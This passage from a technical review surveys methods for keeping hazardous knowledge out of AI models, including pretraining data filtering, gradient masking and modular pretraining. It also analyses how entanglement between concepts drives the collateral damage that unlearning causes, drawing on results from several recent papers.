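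The evidence that filtering kept the knowledge out is stronger than the evidence that unlearning removed it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much training as the unlearning methods in the comparison withstood.

### Viral proteins

Protein language models treat a protein as a string of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. Such a model could help an attacker design a more dangerous virus, and developers often publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins. The models had a widely used design, ESM-2, and between 8 million and 3 billion parameters.

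The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%. For the models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the broadest by 0.161 nats. On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

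Results were similar for predicting how mutations affect a protein, measured by the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results. For non-viral proteins, scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved this correlation by 0.232 without filtering and by 0.231 with all viruses removed from the training data. For viral proteins, it improved by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with viruses removed.

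Filtering improved accuracy on non-viral proteins in a test of whether the models represent which parts of a protein touch each other, by 0.6 percentage points for the largest model. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so filtered models spent more of their training on non-viral proteins, which may explain the gain.

The cost is low partly because training on viral proteins does little to improve these models on other proteins. But the removal was also uneven across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total damage to viral language modelling in the largest model, while that model's predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse. The unfiltered models did not perform well on most viral families, so filtering had little ability to remove. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences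 between model sizes may be due to chance.

Anyone with the missing sequences could also undo the filter's effect cheaply. Fine-tuning the largest model on viral proteins restored its performance for an estimated $47 to $79 of computing time, though the compute needed rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement on unlearning, but the cost of computing alone would deter few attackers.

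Restoring the viral knowledge harmed other abilities more than removing it had. By the time the 650-million-parameter model had recovered that knowledge, its loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. That increase wouldn't matter to an attacker who cares only about viruses.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, so the model still learns from any hazardous document that the classifier misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking, which tolerates missed documents better. The model trains on the unwanted subject, but the method confines what it learns to a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes. It works by masking the gradient, the set of numbers that determines how each training step adjusts each weight.

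For a model that should not know biology, the procedure is as follows.

1. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and hidden units in every layer for biology.
2. When the model reads text labelled as biology, it uses all its weights to make predictions. The developer then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the text.
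3. When the model reads text that is clearly about something else, the developer switches the reserved weights off. The other weights learn to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, the model trains normally with all its weights.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, they tend to absorb more of it, even from unlabelled text. This should limit how much biology step 4 lets into the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

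The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. They compared the result with two filters that used the same compute. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

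| Method | Loss on general subjects | Loss on related subjects | Loss on biology | Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Lower than with no filter | Lowest of the three | Lowest of the three | 325 |
| Strict filter | Lower than with no filter | Highest of the three | In between | 350 |
| Gradient masking | Slightly higher than with no filter | In between | Highest of the three | 350 |

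Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged related subjects less than the strict filter did, but it reduced general ability. Shilov and colleagues give the compute penalty on general knowledge as 6% in their introduction and 5% in their results. Both filters made the model slightly better at general subjects, because it trained on other material in place of the biology.

The researchers also compared the methods at equal general loss, using checkpoints from throughout training. Gradient masking still gave a higher loss on biology, so the model's slightly weaker general ability doesn't explain the stronger removal. That weaker ability may explain some of the resistance to relearning. When the researchers fine-tuned a weakly filtered model from an earlier checkpoint with the same general loss, its progress eventually matched that of the gradient-masked model. The model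 treated with RMU relearned biology within 50 steps.

### Larger models and several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. A company could then train one model and switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects.

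GRAM also loosens the rule that text on a sensitive subject can't update the shared weights, with a setting for how often it can. If every update is allowed, the shared weights learn everything useful in the text, including the sensitive knowledge. Separation is strongest when no updates are allowed, but then the shared weights gain nothing from the text. In their main test on sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues allowed such updates half the time.

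They report costs as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needs to match the altered model's loss. A ratio of 0.94 means that the ordinary model reached that loss 94% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford compare finished models of different sizes instead, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

On simple children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM had a ratio of 0.94 on the general topics, compared with 0.96 for filtering. On a forgotten topic, stories about deadlines, the ratio was 0.61 for GRAM and 0.65 for filtering. GRAM removed slightly more of the forgotten topic but also lost slightly more general capability. In a separate test with 4 to 20 removable topics, the ratio on general topics was lower, about 0.88, but stayed roughly constant as the number of removable topics grew.

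The test on real subject areas used models with 800 million parameters. Roland and colleagues added 160 million tokens on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to 16 billion tokens of general text. With either GRAM or filtering, general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The four subjects made up about 1% of the text, so leaving them out could hardly have reduced general ability much.

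Between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, general performance stayed near the ordinary model's, while the compute ratio on removed virology fell. The falling ratio means that larger altered models lagged further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology. They still predicted virology text better than smaller altered models did, as Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work.

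When the labels of half the training data were hidden, GRAM removed the sensitive subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did. A developer who can't label everything might therefore accept a slightly greater loss of general capability in return for better removal.

### Where the cost comes from

Some of the measured cost comes from filters that discard harmless text. In the final phase of *Deep Ignorance*, the second-stage classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged. If the same share of flagged documents was harmless in the main phase, the filter needlessly discarded about 4% of that phase's documents. Shilov and colleagues report that this classifier caught 98% of the hazardous text, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

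Discarding harmless text reduces a model's capability only slightly when there is plenty of other text to replace it, but the loss could grow as developers run short of new text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) filtered a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl in five ways, keeping between 2% and 50% of it. The filters selected for quality, for example by removing repetitive pages. They trained models for many passes on each filtered version and on the unfiltered sample. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

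Mohri and colleagues found that large models benefited even from extra documents whose words were in random order. They removed far more text than a biology filter would, and for a different reason, so their results don't show how much capability a model would lose if biology were removed. The results do suggest that a large model that trains for long enough can learn something useful from almost any harmless document a filter throws away.

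Restrictions on training also reduce capability, and the bilingual stories isolate this effect fairly well. Shilov and colleagues compared gradient masking with a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish text. The filtered model reached the gradient-masked model's final English loss 80% of the way through training. The likely cause is the way gradient masking restricts which weights can learn from which text, rather than a lack of English data, since both models trained on all the English text.

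Restrictions on training probably also account for most of the 5–6% penalty on Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, so losing the benefit of all the biology articles would be equivalent to losing only about 3.7% of the compute, even if the model learned as much about history and geography from a biology article as from an article on those subjects. The model learned less from the biology articles, since replacing them with other articles improved its general performance.

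Better labels and training methods could reduce both of these costs, but the loss of shared knowledge depends on the concept itself, because some text that teaches the unwanted subject also teaches subjects worth keeping. Compared with no filter, for example, the weak Wikipedia filter made the model better at general subjects but worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The extra text on other subjects didn't make up for the missing biology. Some of this damage could be due to labelling, because each article had only one topic label, and an article labelled as biology may have contained a lot of medicine.

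More training can make up for the loss of some kinds of shared knowledge but not others. A model that misses the grammar in a virology paper can learn it from any other text. But if a fact needed for vaccine research appears only in the removed papers, training on other text can't supply it. Loss-matched compute doesn't distinguish between these cases. A slowdown of 5% could mean that the model is slightly worse at everything, or that it has lost a few facts completely and is otherwise nearly unchanged.

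## Entanglement: why the same removal costs more in some models

When a fact appears only in the removed text, no training method can preserve it. But the damage from unlearning can also differ several-fold between models that learned from the same text. Researchers call the cause "entanglement" in both cases, although the causes are different.

One form of entanglement is statistical dependence between subjects in the world. Polar bears are bears, so a model that can't draw bears can't draw polar bears. The mutual information I(A;Y) measures this dependence, and the earlier task bounds follow from it.

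The other cause is shared structure inside a particular model, where the same weights or directions serve two subjects that may be unrelated. Suppose A and B are independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1. One model stores them as X = (A, B) and another as X = (A + B, A − B). In the first model, an engineer can remove A by deleting the first coordinate, without affecting B. In the second, deleting A − B leaves A + B, which reveals both tosses when they match and neither when they differ. On average, this edit leaves half a bit of information about A and removes half a bit about B.

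Both models contain the same information, and an engineer who knew how the second one stored A and B could recover both and delete only A. Rearranging a representation reversibly doesn't change the mutual information terms in the earlier bounds. Shared structure therefore can't raise the minimum information that perfect erasure destroys, but it can make that minimum harder for a practical method to reach.

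### Measuring entanglement

There is no agreed measure. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) lists earlier work that diagnosed the interaction between forget and retain data through loss, gradients, instability, coherence or similarity of meaning. One common measure comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, and later work calls it the variance entanglement score. It divides the spread within the forget and retain sets by the separation between them:

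score = (s_F + s_R) / ½(‖m_F − m‖² + ‖m_R − m‖²).

Here m_F and m_R are the average vectors of the two sets, m is the average of all the vectors, and s_F and s_R are the average squared distances of each set's vectors from its own average. For two sets of equal size on a line, each with variance 1, the score is 2 when their averages are 2 apart and 8 when they are 1 apart.

The score depends only on averages and spreads, so it can miss a separation that a nonlinear probe would find. In the square of four points, for example, the score is infinite because both groups have the same average. Maximum mean discrepancy avoids this problem by adding the average similarity within each group and subtracting twice the average similarity between the groups. With similarity defined as exp(−distance²/4), as before, its squared value for the four points is 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.74 = 0.40, whereas identical distributions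 would give zero.

Another approach treats each concept as a region of the representation space and measures the share of the target's region that lies close to other concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) call this share κ in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They estimate it from 50 vectors per concept, as the fraction of the target's vectors that have a neighbouring concept's vector within a set radius. The radius is the median distance between two of the target's own vectors, which is large enough that the estimate can be well above zero even when the regions only touch. For example, if the target filled the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and its neighbour filled the interval from 1 to 2, the radius and the estimate would both be 0.29.

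### Evidence from changing the data

Early studies kept the model the same and varied what it had to forget. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues trained image classifiers, sorted the training images by how far their vectors lay from the average, and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On one dataset, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method did worse on the highly entangled sets, especially methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images. Teaching a wrong label for one image probably also changes the prediction for a retained image with a similar vector.

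This design can't isolate entanglement, because images near the average may also be more typical or easier to classify. The same researchers found that images the model had memorised were harder to unlearn, and memorised images tend to be unusual.

Language models show a similar pattern. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on fictional authors, reports that unlearning some of these authors quickly degraded answers about the retained fictional authors, while answers about real authors held up better.

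In a single training step, a small change δ to the weights alters the forget loss by about g_F · δ and the retain loss by about g_R · δ, where g_F and g_R are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point the same way, any step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss. Otherwise, a step can follow the component of g_F perpendicular to g_R, which raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives an exact threshold beyond which no single step can meet both a forgetting target and a limit on retain damage. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the stability of training.

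*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes the loss of capability to dependence between the forget set and the rest of the training data, rather than to the state of a particular model. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it would do about as well on those examples as on new ones. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, can push its score there below this level, but only by making the model worse on new examples too.

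### Six models trained on the same text

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varies the model while keeping the data the same. The researchers trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and separated biology from everything else with gradient masking, which confines knowledge of a subject to reserved weights. They applied the masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, so the models still had biology knowledge to unlearn.

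More masking separated biology further from the retained subjects, as measured by the variance entanglement score and two other measures, including maximum mean discrepancy. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking. The separation between retained and adjacent subjects, which served as a control, grew only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with several settings and five random seeds for each. They compared the retain cost at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

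| Unlearning method | What it does | Retain cost of the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently | About 4 times as high |
| RMU | Pushes internal vectors for biology text in a random direction | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence | Trains on retained text while moving the weights far from their original values | About 1.3 times as high |

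The result for weighted gradient ascent is the clearest, and the adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) showed the same fourfold difference. With weight divergence, the standard errors of the models' results overlapped. RMU did very little damage to any model, so its fourfold difference is between two tiny losses. The model with 20% masking did about as well under RMU as the well-separated ones, although its representations were much more entangled. On adjacent subjects, the models followed no clear order under RMU.

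All six models learned from the same text, so dependence between biology and other subjects can't explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. Most obviously, it may have changed where biology knowledge is stored. Unlearning might be easier when that knowledge sits in a few weights, even if the representations overlap as much as before.

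The comparison also leaves out any damage that gradient masking had already done, such as the 5–6% compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues found, because the researchers measured damage from each model's own starting loss. And because the models started with different losses, an equal rise of 0.4 does not necessarily mean they ended up knowing equally little biology. The researchers did not test how quickly the models could relearn it, so some of the reduction in damage may come from knowledge being easier to suppress rather than easier to remove.

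### A bound based on overlap

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that overlap makes damage unavoidable. They study diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps guided by a text prompt. Let X be the vector that a prompt produces at one layer and one step, and Z the corresponding vector after unlearning. Their theorem is

damage ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Damage is the average distance between X and Z over prompts for all the other concepts. ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. When a vector moves by one unit, the probability that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most L.

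This smoothness premise implies that if a prompt always produced a horse and now does so with probability at most ε, its vector must have moved at least (1 − ε)/L. The researchers also assume a minimum movement separately, and they checked that assumption for six methods that erase horses. With their estimate of 0.174 for L and ε = 0.05, the minimum is 5.5, and the measured movements averaged roughly 6 to 16.

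That is reasonable support, but it covers one concept at one layer. They estimated L by changing prompts in the unedited model, whereas the proof is about the difference between the unedited model and the edited one. They also report that a method called SEOT caused no measurable movement at another layer, yet it stopped 98% of the prompts naming a castle from producing one. Information can reach the final picture by routes that bypass the layer, so a concept can disappear without much movement there. The region for horses also includes prompts that only sometimes produce a horse, and these don't have to move as far.

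The next step of the proof requires vectors near the target's region to move as far as those inside it. By the smoothness premise, the vector of a prompt that never produces a horse is at least 1/L away from the vector of any prompt that always does. An ordinary donkey prompt can therefore count as overlapping only because the definition of κ widens every region by a margin. Wang and colleagues extend the minimum movement across this margin "by continuity", but a continuous movement can fall to zero within the margin, so the donkey prompts' vectors may not move at all.

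The last step, which connects κ to damage, is the weakest. κ is a share of the target's region, while damage is an average over prompts for every other concept. The proof in the appendix assumes that at least a fraction κ of those prompts fall in the overlap. In the main experiments, which used 65 concepts, horse has seven neighbours among the other 64, and Wang and colleagues say that the rest contribute negligible overlap. Even if every neighbour prompt fell in the overlap, that would be 11% of the other prompts, far below the estimated κ of 0.81. Adding unrelated concepts would lower the average damage further without changing κ.

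If s is the actual share of other prompts in the overlap, and those prompts move as far as the target, the same argument gives damage ≥ s(1 − ε)/L. For horse, this is at most about a seventh of the published bound.

### What thirteen methods did to neighbouring concepts

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image model. They measured erasure by how often prompts naming the target no longer produced it, and neighbour preservation by how well a classifier recognised pictures of related concepts, compared with the original model. Averaged over five targets, no method exceeded both 90% erasure and 80% neighbour preservation. TRUST came fairly close, with 94% erasure and 76% preservation. STEREO, which searches for alternative ways to prompt the target and suppresses those too, reached almost 100% erasure but only 18% preservation.

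The table shows neighbour preservation for STEREO and for AdvUnlearn, which also trains against adversarial prompts.

| Erased concept | Estimated κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | 83% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | 72% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | 71% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | 67% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | 63% |

Damage rises with κ for both methods, but the choice of method matters more. AdvUnlearn stopped all prompts from producing a cat, both those that named one and those that described a typical cat scene without the word. STEREO did far more damage to the neighbours, even though 7% of each kind of prompt still produced a cat. Most of STEREO's damage was therefore avoidable, at least for cats.

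Tests of five more targets with four methods showed a weaker trend. Average neighbour preservation fell from 65% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 59% for car (κ = 0.83). The amount of erasure varied widely in these tests, so the comparison is less exact.

For the most entangled targets, part of the damage follows from what the words mean. The five neighbours of dog are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. These are all dogs, so a model that never draws a dog can't draw any of them. The classifier chooses one label per picture, so it counts a picture labelled "labrador" as a preserved neighbour rather than a failure to erase dogs. Similarly, the estimated κ for horse is 0.78 with mares alone and 0.81 with all seven neighbours. The neighbours of castle, such as palace and cathedral, are mostly separate kinds of building. The measured trend therefore reflects both overlap inside the model and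 real-world dependence between the concepts.

Wang and colleagues also tested the formula by calculating L for STEREO. They divided κ(1 − ε) by the distance that neighbours' vectors moved and got nearly the same value for all five concepts, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. They take this as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But they measured the movement at one layer and κ at another. With their κ estimates for the layer where they measured movement, the same calculation gives values that no longer agree, ranging from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

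Movement is also a poor guide to lost ability. A method called ESD moved the vectors of dog's neighbours by 235 units on average and preserved 94% of the neighbours, while STEREO moved them by 257 units and preserved 2%. ESD erased fewer dogs, but the comparison shows that even a correct lower bound on movement would be little help in estimating how many neighbours a model must lose.

### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

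*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound based on weights instead of overlapping regions. The paper studies multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. Its proposition separates knowledge a model gained in recent fine-tuning from knowledge it learned in its original training.

For fine-tuned knowledge, the necessary retain cost is zero, because the developer can restore the weights from before fine-tuning. This is true by construction, since that earlier model is the baseline for the cost. Restoring the weights also removes anything useful the model learned in the same fine-tuning run, but the retain cost excludes that loss.

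For pretrained knowledge, let d be the required drop in the target score. The proposition makes three assumptions:

- The target score changes by at most K for each unit that the weights move. Forgetting therefore requires a movement of at least d/K.
- The original model is nearly optimal on retained knowledge, so a small movement improves the retained score by at most e per unit.
- Every movement of length r, in any direction, also carries a penalty of at least μr²/2 on the retained score.

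The retain cost of a movement of length r is then at least μr²/2 − er. Substituting the smallest possible movement gives

retain cost ≥ μd²/(2K²) − ed/K,

which is positive if e is less than μd/(2K). With d, K and μ all equal to 1 and e equal to 0.1, the cost is at least 0.4.

The algebra is correct, but the third assumption, that every sizeable change to the weights hurts retained knowledge, comes close to assuming the conclusion. In many networks, scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it can leave every output the same. If a model is already optimal on retained knowledge, such a change contradicts the assumption. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and the bound conditional.

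One result from their own benchmark fits the proposition poorly. They tested a method called SCRUB on Qwen3-VL-8B, using real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the model knew from pretraining. The average of six scores fell from 73.0 to 16.4 on the forget questions but rose from 71.5 to 75.4 on the retain questions. The test questions and pictures were new, but SCRUB had trained on other questions about the same retained concepts, so the rise may reflect practice. SCRUB may also have caused damage that these scores don't measure. Still, the original model was clearly not optimal on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

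The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge has some experimental support. When Chew and colleagues used an unlearning method called NPO, scores on fictional people and landmarks that they had added by fine-tuning fell sharply within one pass through the data, while scores on real ones fell much more slowly. This measures the speed of forgetting, not the damage to other capabilities, and the gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods. But it is a reason not to assume that removing virology will do as little damage as removing fictional authors.

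### Unlearning without the retained data

SCRUB could protect retained knowledge because it had examples of that knowledge. Other methods receive only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that such methods can't always reproduce the model that retraining would give.

Suppose a learner returns the lowest positively labeled point on a line. It returns 3 for a dataset with positive points at 3, 4 and 95, and also for one with positive points at 3, 90 and 95. After the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. A method given only the answer 3 and the deletion request has the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably produce the right result for each. If ten datasets lead to the same model but to ten clearly different models after deletion and retraining,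 any such method succeeds at most a tenth of the time on at least one of the datasets.

A learner can avoid the problem by storing more information. Radić and colleagues show that if the ordinary answer in such a problem contains 10 bits about the dataset, being able to delete up to 100 examples exactly can require storing about 1,000 bits. This limit doesn't apply to a learner that stores its entire dataset, so the result depends on the learning method. They haven't calculated the limit for modern language models.

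Their target is also stricter than removing a capability, since the unlearned model must match a retrained one. But the argument explains one way that unlearning can damage shared knowledge. Suppose the data to be unlearned is a virology paper, and a textbook that stays in the training data states one of the same facts. A model retrained without the paper would still learn that fact from the textbook. If the textbook had never been in the training data, the retrained model would lack the fact. When the original trained model is the same in both cases, a method that uses only that model and the paper has no way to determine whether to protect the fact.

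A method can use retained data to repair some of the damage. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes one that first removes the target while protecting less related examples, then adjusts the model to recover accuracy on closely related ones. In image and language tests, the paper reports higher accuracy on the closely related examples than earlier methods achieved, so some of the accuracy lost under those methods was avoidable without training a new model.

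### Do well-connected facts survive?

Entanglement can also affect which facts remain after a model is made to forget them. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this on four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using facts about Harry Potter and about United States senators. For each subject, they built a network linking people, places and things that appear together in the source text. They gave a question a higher score if it named more of these entities and if the entities were closer to the subject's central figures.

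Before unlearning, models answered higher-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Unlearning with WHP, which retrains the model to give generic continuations, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so models still retained well-connected facts more often. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so models retained well-connected facts less often.

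Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP suppresses answers but leaves the underlying associations intact, while gradient ascent repeatedly damages weights shared by connected facts. Their senators result is consistent with this account of WHP, which lowered the largest model's recall only from 55.5% to 50.6%. The original correlation may therefore have survived largely because the model kept most of the knowledge.

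To test for a causal effect, they rewrote questions to name more entities, for instance by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. For low-scoring questions, recall rose from 11% to 69% after WHP and fell from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. The experiment shows that wording matters, but it can't establish that entanglement inside the model caused the difference, because naming the bill gives the model a clue without changing how it stores the fact.

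The scores may still help a developer decide what to check. A classifier used them, along with the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the wording, to predict which facts would survive. Given one question that a model still answered correctly and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked them in the right order 83% of the time.

### A property of the concept or of the model?

Overlap measurements vary too much between models to be a property of the concept alone. Halfway through generating an image, the estimated κ for castle is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in the newer SDXL. Cat is far more entangled than castle in the older model, but less entangled in SDXL, where its κ is 0.65. The estimate also varies within a model, and κ for castle in v1.4 is 0.77 at an earlier step. ESD damaged the neighbours of castle slightly more than the neighbours of cat in both models,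 even though the order of their κ values reversed.

A bound that uses one model's overlap can therefore apply, at most, to edits of that model. Training a different model may give a different κ and a different minimum cost. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests the difference can be large, since the retain cost fell by up to three quarters with no change in the data.

No training method can change a dependence that exists in the world, such as the fact that all labradors are dogs. The I(A;Y) bound holds for every architecture and training method, as long as the model's representation contains the information linking the two subjects.

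Training more models can show that a capability loss was avoidable. Any loss that remains after the best attempt could still be avoidable, since someone may find a better way to separate the subjects. To show that the remaining loss is unavoidable, one would have to identify what the subjects share, which is easy for dogs and labradors but much harder for virology and vaccine research.

For a finished model, κ can still serve as a warning before unlearning begins. In Wang and colleagues' per-concept results, only castle and snake, the two targets with the lowest κ, had both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% neighbour preservation. But a developer can't tell from a high κ alone whether retraining would help, because the model could happen to store two separable subjects together, or one subject may be part of the other.
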